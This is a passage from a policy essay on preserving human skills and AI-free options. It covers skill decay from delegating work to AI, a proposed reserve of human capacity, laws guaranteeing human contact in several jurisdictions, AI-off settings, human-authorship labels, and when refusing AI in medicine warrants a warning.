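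If D stays fixed and ε is small enough to ignore, skill settles where learning and forgetting balance:

H = 1 − (β/α) × D/(1 − D)

Suppose forgetting is a tenth as fast as learning. Someone who hands half of their work to AI keeps a skill level of 0.9. If they hand over 80%, the level is 0.6, and at 90% it is only 0.1. A little more practice therefore makes a large difference to people who do almost everything with AI.

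The full simulation followed 100 people for 200 steps, with AI's ability set at 0.9. When AI never failed, average skill fell to 0.127. When it was unavailable a quarter of the time, skill settled at 0.346, or 2.7 times as high. In a separate set of runs, in which AI failed 5% of the time, making people do a fifth of their tasks unaided raised skill from 0.159 to 0.305.

These results come from equations rather than observations of workers. Park and colleagues assumed that people forget in proportion to how much they delegate, and that unaided work restores skill, so interruptions were bound to help. They also assumed that each newcomer arrives with only the current average skill, so a decline in one generation lowers the starting point of the next. Sensitivity tests without this last assumption gave similar results, but the changes took longer to appear.

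The evidence for the forgetting rates is thin. Park and colleagues set each rate from a single measured decline. One of these, the decline in the Polish clinics, may have had other causes. For airline pilots, they treated the 38% who failed a test as a 38% loss of skill. They also fitted the learning equation to mathematics scores in 15 countries, using internet access as a stand-in for delegation. The fit was close, but they acknowledge that it does not establish a cause.

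Their most alarming conclusion is that a society could need centuries to recover skills it had handed to AI for a decade. The accounting firm's recovery is a small-scale counterexample, though the firm could study old files and consult outsiders who still understood the work.

Even if the simulation is right, accidental outages are too rare to maintain anyone's skills. A service that is down for 15 hours a year is unavailable 0.2% of the time, not 25%. People would have to plan time to practice without AI, which could substantially reduce output. Park and colleagues estimate that one AI-free day a week would reduce that day's output by about 20%, but clerks who are three times as productive with AI would lose two thirds of theirs.

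Non-users also play a modest role in the simulation. When Park and colleagues let people's behavior vary, those who used AI little kept most of their skill and raised the average skill level, so the outcome was less bleak than when everyone behaved alike. As in the clerks' office, a higher average helps only if the skilled people are where the failure happens.

### A reserve of human skill

Governments could pay people to keep certain skills that employers no longer need. *Position: Strategic Resilience Requires the Targeted Maintenance of Human Technical Capacities*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a Strategic Human Capacity Reserve. Besides outages, the paper also covers how people could keep power over critical systems if advanced AI runs them, which might mean doing without an AI that still works but that nobody trusts. It presents the reserve as a subject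 for research and calls for work on threat modelling, skill measurement and policy development.

As with Sweden's banknote depots, the case for public money is that no single company gains enough from preparing for a rare national emergency. A reserve of people needs more upkeep than a store of banknotes, because people forget, retire and need their knowledge updated. Former power-grid operators would need regular exercises on the current grid, so the main expense would be training time. The clerk example suggests choosing people who already work in the critical job, rather than seeking out deliberate non-users of AI, and paying for them to practise.

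The paper also describes a problem that practice cannot solve, which it calls supersession. AI may come to do things that no human expert ever could. If a grid stays stable only because AI makes thousands of adjustments a minute, operators cannot take over by hand, however well they have kept up their skills. They would need a simpler way of running the grid, probably with less power for customers, and engineers would have to design it in advance.

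The US Navy has already revived celestial navigation, the method of finding a ship's position from the sun and stars, as a backup to satellite navigation. The US Naval Academy dropped its course in the subject in 1998 because satellite navigation was easier and far more accurate. The Navy resumed training ships' navigators in 2011, and the Academy brought the subject back in 2015 out of concern that an enemy could jam or hack the satellite system.

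The revival was small, with midshipmen at first receiving about three hours of instruction within a broader navigation course. That is enough to understand the method but not to rely on it at sea, so by Shelby's standard the fallback is trained navigators who keep practising. They also need a sextant, an accurate clock and printed tables, none of which requires a satellite. A good navigator can fix a ship's position to within a mile or two, which is adequate in mid-ocean but not in a narrow channel.

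The Navy did not have to relearn celestial navigation from old books, because the US Merchant Marine Academy, which trains officers for commercial ships, had never stopped teaching it. The academy's students also used satellite navigation, but they needed celestial navigation to pass the Coast Guard's licensing exam.

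## Laws and products that keep an option without AI

Legal rules can keep human or offline services available, much as a licensing exam kept celestial navigation alive, but none of the main rules guarantees a service without AI. They provide for a person to talk to, a human review of an automated decision, or a counter and a telephone number. Software settings that turn AI off and labels for human-made work come closer to an AI-free option, but they are voluntary and cover only part of the AI that people encounter.

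| Rule | Who holds the right | Against whom | What it guarantees | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 22 of the EU's data protection law | Anyone the decision concerns | Companies and public bodies | Limits on fully automated decisions, often just human review | In force |
| Spain's Law 10/2025 | Customers | Basic services and large firms | A conversation with a person | In force, with a deadline of 28 December for firms to comply |
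| California's AB 1609 | Customers in California | Large firms that use chatbots | A conversation with a person, or a callback | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Geneva and Neuchâtel constitutions | Everyone | The canton | An "offline life", which in Neuchâtel includes human contact with officials | In force |
| Brussels digital rules | Users of public services | Public authorities in Brussels | A counter, a telephone service and post | In force |

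### Automated decisions under Article 22

The oldest of these rules is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right covers a bank's automatic refusal of a mortgage but not a chatbot's wrong answer about opening hours.

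The exceptions to Article 22 are broad. According to *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, an organisation may automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if the law authorises it, or if the person expressly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, Article 22 guarantees only that the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result.

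The word "solely" leaves another gap, because the rule doesn't apply when a loan officer seriously weighs an AI's score before deciding. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. Regulators also don't count merely clicking "approve" as human involvement, though an applicant can rarely find out how carefully a clerk checked the decision.

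Under the GDPR, consent is valid only if the person can refuse without suffering for it, so a lender that relies on the consent exception needs another way to decide about people who refuse. A lender that relies on the contract exception does not. In 2025 the European Commission proposed widening the contract exception, which would have let companies automate a decision for a contract even where a human could have made it.

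EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would abandon the current prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft compromise among member states left the change out, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, but a Council of the EU note shows that governments were still negotiating the wider package in April 2026. For now, Article 22 remains in force in the EU, while Articles 22A to 22D have replaced it in the UK, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. The UK version allows most automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards such as human review.

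### Reaching a person in customer service

Spain has set the most demanding standard for customer service. BOE's *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (2025) bans firms from using answering machines or similar systems as their only form of customer service. Anyone who calls or writes online can ask for a person at any point, and that person must reply in real time. Dissatisfied customers can ask for a supervisor, and firms may not cut them off for waiting too long. People aged 65 and over get priority by phone, which should help the age group least likely to use chatbots.

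The law covers water, energy, passenger transport and postal companies of any size. It also covers other firms with at least 250 workers, more than €50 million in turnover or a balance sheet above €43 million. Banks and telephone companies mainly follow their own sectors' rules. The law took effect on 28 December 2025, and firms have 12 months to adapt, according to KPMG (2026).

Firms must answer 95% of requests for a person in under three minutes "on average", so some callers can wait much longer. If 70 of every 100 callers wait one minute and 25 wait eight, the average for those 95 is 2.8 minutes, and the other five could wait an hour. Even so, enforcement is much stronger than for Sweden's duty to accept cash. Firms must commission a yearly audit and prove their own compliance, and authorities can fine them under consumer law.

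The Spanish law also expressly allows AI in customer service. Customers are guaranteed a conversation with a person, but that person may read out whatever an AI assistant suggests without using their own judgment.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's rule into law on 28 September 2026. Faisal's *California Gives Customers the Right to a Human Agent* (2026) explains that it applies to private businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue that offer customers a chatbot. A customer who asks for a person must get one within 15 minutes or a callback within one business day, and the business may not pass its chatbot off as human. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), however, businesses only have to try to meet the 15-minute limit. A recorded phone menu would presumably not count as a chatbot, so a company that uses only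 a menu may not have to provide callers with a person.

Other states are passing similar laws, according to *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (Elliott, 2026), but Congress has not passed one. A federal bill, the *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (GovInfo, 2025), went to a Senate committee in July 2025. It would require businesses to disclose at the start of a call whether they are using AI or an agent abroad, and to transfer callers on request to a person in the United States, according to the National Law Review. The sponsors want to protect jobs as well as customers, according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. The aim of protecting jobs explains the rule on location, which does little for callers who only want a refund.

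In July 2026, Wilson (2026) reported on a similar right for shoppers across the EU in *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*. The right appears to come from a directive on financial services sold at a distance, such as insurance bought online. If so, shoppers who want to talk to a human about a late parcel will have to rely on national law.

### Offline rights in Switzerland and Brussels

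Article 21A of the Canton de Genève's *Constitution* gives everyone a right to "digital integrity", which includes a right to an offline life, but it does not define an offline life. Geneva's voters approved the article in June 2023. Neuchâtel copied most of the wording, and voters there approved their version in November 2024 with 91.5% in favour on a turnout of 33%, according to the Canton de Neuchâtel.

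*Intégrité numérique* (2024), the Grand Conseil de Neuchâtel committee report behind the Neuchâtel article, interprets the right to an offline life as a right to deal with the administration without a computer and to reach a human being there. The right binds only the canton, since federal law governs how companies handle data. The committee added that the article does not directly target AI. A resident can therefore insist on discussing her taxes with an official, but the article does not stop the tax office from using AI to check her return.

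The committee also expected no new legislation in the short term and no new spending. The data protection commissioner doubted that the article would solve much, and said the office had 1.8 full-time posts to oversee every cantonal and local body.

Zurich's voters considered a stronger version. The initiative's text, published by the Kantonsrat Zürich, included a right to an offline life and a right not to be judged by a machine. The second right would have come closer to banning AI decisions by public bodies than any rule in the table. The cantonal parliament opposed the initiative by 170 votes to 5 because it thought the initiative went too far and would be hard to implement, according to the University of Fribourg's *Kantonale Volksabstimmungen vom 30. November 2025* (2025). Die Mitte (2025), a centrist party, gave the example that universities would always have to offer exams in person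 as well as online. Voters rejected both the initiative and a milder counter-proposal (Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich, *Kantonale Volksabstimmung vom 30. November 2025*, 2025). An offline right may be easier to approve before anyone has worked out what it would require.

The Brussels rules, which date from early 2024, are the most concrete about public services. They let authorities put services online, provided they keep a counter, a telephone service and a postal address. Authorities may replace these three channels with alternatives that offer at least equivalent service, and may skip accessibility measures that would be a disproportionate burden. A group of 24 associations and unions went to court because they feared the exceptions would make the requirements ineffective.

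The challengers lost the case but got most of what they wanted. In September 2025 Belgium's constitutional court upheld the rules on condition that any alternative is itself non-digital, such as a travelling office. It also held that the burden exception never lets an authority drop the guarantee altogether (Cour constitutionnelle, *La Cour rejette le recours dirigé contre la législation bruxelloise*, 2025). Lire et Ecrire (2025), a literacy association that brought the case, welcomed the ruling as a refusal of all-digital government. But the guarantee concerns how residents reach an office, so a clerk can still accept a paper form at the counter and enter it into an AI system. Only Article 22 then limits what the system may decide.

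### Switches that turn AI off

Some companies let users avoid AI features. In January 2026 the search engine DuckDuckGo, which markets itself on privacy, opened a version of its site without AI answers. In February Mozilla added a control to its Firefox browser that blocks all generative AI features, including future ones. Google has offered a "Web" filter since 2024 that shows only links. Vivaldi, a smaller browser, said in 2025 that it would not add a chatbot or a summariser.

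DuckDuckGo also asked visitors to vote on AI in search, and about 90% of the roughly 175,000 votes were against it. The vote is a poor guide to take-up, because people who dislike AI had more reason to vote and privacy-minded users are not typical. There seem to be no public figures on how many people have turned AI off in any of these products. The share is probably small, because most people never change a program's settings, and people who are merely uninterested in AI can scroll past it.

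The switches also cover less than a user might assume. Blocking AI in Firefox does not affect the chatbot on a bank's website. A search page without AI summaries still ranks links with machine learning and may lead to articles that a language model wrote. This is enough for someone who only wants to avoid reading AI summaries, but someone who objects to how companies train their models has removed only the AI they can see.

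### Labels for human-made work

Producers can label work as made without AI, much as they label meat "GM-free". The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, launched a "Human Authored" mark in 2025. Authors register a book and promise that a human wrote the text, apart from minor help such as spelling checks, and readers can look the book up in a public database. The Guild can act against misuse because it owns the trademark, but it relies on authors' honesty. The "Not By AI" badge is looser. Creators may use it if humans made at least 90% of the work, so work with the badge may still include some AI-made material.

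Nobody can verify such a label from the finished text, because AI detectors too often flag human writing and miss AI writing. Records of the process are better evidence, such as an author's dated drafts or an illustrator's layered files or recording of the drawing. These take effort to fake, though a determined cheat could copy out an AI's draft by hand. For photographs, some cameras attach a cryptographic signature when the picture is taken, and editing programs can add a record of later changes. A valid signature shows which camera took the picture, but somebody could still have photographed an AI image on a screen. Many websites strip out this data, so a missing signature doesn't indicate whether AI was used.

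Random audits would deter cheating if the penalty were large enough. If a label adds £500 in sales per book, the organisation audits 5% of books each year, and an audit catches 60% of cheats, then an author who cheats has a 3% chance of getting caught. The penalty would have to exceed about £16,700 to make cheating unprofitable, and few authors' groups could collect that much. Public embarrassment may also work, at least for writers with a reputation to lose.

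### Why keep an option without AI

The argument from consent is that agreeing to AI means little when refusing it means going without electricity. Most British adults already think AI would be difficult or impossible to avoid. A reasonably good alternative gives their agreement some meaning, but people have little real choice if they can use a chatbot now or wait three weeks for a person. The argument is strong for taxes, welfare and water, where people cannot go elsewhere, and much weaker for video games.

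A second argument is that people who insist on speaking to a person help to keep human staff available as a fallback for everyone else. But none of the customer service rules above requires staff to be able to work without AI, so human service could fail along with the chatbot.

Supporters also point to people whom AI serves badly. Lire et Ecrire argues that some people will always need a counter or a telephone, partly because training can't keep up with changes in technology. This argument is convincing for online forms but less clearly so for AI. Offline options and AI-free options do not always help the same people, since someone who cannot read a form may manage quite well with an AI that speaks her language on the telephone.

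People probably need a human most when their case is unusual or the system has made a mistake. Liberties, a European civil liberties group, cites the Dutch benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. A risk-scoring model that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk had helped choose whom to investigate. Officials reviewed the cases it flagged, but they did not know why it had flagged them. A right to a human decision would not have protected these parents unless the official could also see the model's reasons and had the time to examine the case and the authority to disagree.

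### Cost and second-class service

Doctorow (2026), in *Californians have the legal right to bypass customer service chatbots*, argues that companies mostly hand a task to AI when they don't care whether it is done well. This is too sweeping, since a hospital that cares about diagnosis might still choose AI if AI makes fewer mistakes. The argument also weakens the case for relying on a right to speak to a human, because a company that doesn't care about its callers can neglect a human telephone line just as easily.

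Critics of mandatory human service say it may not give customers what they want. *The Proposed US Bill to Mandate Human Customer Support* (Mitchell, 2025) reports analysts' warnings that the federal bill could create more problems than it solves. In CX Today's *US Senators Propose Bill to Mandate the Right to Human Customer Service*, one analyst, Justin Robbins, said that customers care about speed, clarity and control, and that a human agent alone does not guarantee good service. But being able to leave a chatbot is a form of control, and Robbins agreed that the bill would give people more choice. His point better supports setting standards for human service than doing without it.

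A human option can get worse without anyone intending it. Suppose a firm has 100 agents who take 600 calls an hour, at ten minutes each. AI takes over 80% of the calls, so the firm keeps 20 agents for the remaining 120. But those are the harder calls, and they last 15 minutes each. The 20 agents can handle only 80 an hour, so the queue grows by 40 callers every hour. After three hours, a new caller waits an hour and a half. The firm needs at least 30 agents, and without them the long waits will make the AI look like the better service.

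The opposite risk is that good human service becomes a luxury, with a personal adviser for wealthy bank customers and a chatbot for everyone else. Spain's law guards against both risks. It requires customer service to be free and bars firms from earning money from it, and its three-minute target would force the firm in the example to hire. California's callback option makes it easier for firms to operate with too few staff. Brussels requires "equivalent" service, which is harder to measure than waiting time but covers more of what matters.

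Everyone pays for these protections through prices or taxes, including people who are happy to use a chatbot. The cost per customer is probably small for large firms, because only some callers will ask for a person. A small firm might have to keep someone by the telephone all day for a handful of calls, so it makes sense to exempt most small firms, as Spain and California do.

### When refusing AI should come with a warning

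An AI-free option is harder to justify when the AI is much better than the alternative. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), Microsoft AI describes a study it published in *Science* in October 2026. The company's system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist doctors worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. In the very hard cases, the doctors had reference materials.

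| Correct diagnoses | AI | Doctors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The second row matters more to most patients. If the results were the same in real care, refusing the AI would raise the chance of a wrong diagnosis from 20% to 53%, which a patient would surely want to know before refusing.

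In real care, unlike in a simulation, a doctor can examine the patient and call a specialist, and a correct diagnosis doesn't always change the treatment. The study also compares AI alone with doctors alone, while most hospitals would have a doctor use the AI. A patient deciding whether to refuse needs to know how well her doctor does with and without the tool, which these figures don't show.

In *Truman v. Thomas* (1980), the California Supreme Court held that doctors must tell patients about the material risks of declining a recommended test. The case concerned a woman who had put off a smear test and died of cervical cancer. The same principle would apply to AI once a hospital recommends it and has good evidence from similar patients that going without it is riskier. Microsoft's study is enough evidence for a doctor to tell a patient that AI might catch something the doctor would miss,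 but not to quote her a 53% chance of error.

The evidence also has to concern the particular task. Experienced endoscopists in the Norwegian trial found no more polyps with AI than without it, so there would have been no basis for warning their patients against declining AI. Patients who rely on AI alone deserve a warning too, since MAI-DxO was wrong in a fifth of the typical cases. The organisation that saves money when people choose AI should not be the only one to write the warning. An electricity company has no good reason to warn callers against talking to a person, although it could usefully tell them how long they will wait.

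### Refusing, providing and paying

A "right to refuse AI" can mean letting individuals decline it, requiring providers to offer an alternative, or paying to keep people able to work without it. These policies place different burdens on different people, and adopting one does not bring about the others.

If the law only lets patients refuse AI, a hospital whose radiologists use it may tell a patient that it has no other way to read her scan. Her refusal costs the hospital almost nothing, but she may have to travel to have the scan read. If the law also requires the hospital to offer an alternative, one of its radiologists must read the scan without AI, or the hospital must pay a radiologist elsewhere to do so. Spain, California and Brussels have required alternatives for customer service and public offices.

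Neither policy prepares the hospital for an AI failure. If 1% of patients refuse, the radiologists read 400 scans a year without AI, or 100 each, which is two and a half days of practice at 40 scans a day. To stay able to work without AI, each might need to read one scan in ten unaided, or 1,000 a year, and somebody would have to pay for the extra time. Sweden's banknote depots and the proposed reserve of human skills are policies of this third kind, which work even if nobody refuses anything.

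Paying to keep radiologists able to read scans without AI can also conflict with patients' wishes. Most of the scans they read for practice would belong to people who had not asked to go without AI, and some of those people would be worse off as a result. The hospital can avoid this by having the radiologist decide first and the AI check the scan afterwards, except for patients who have refused AI.
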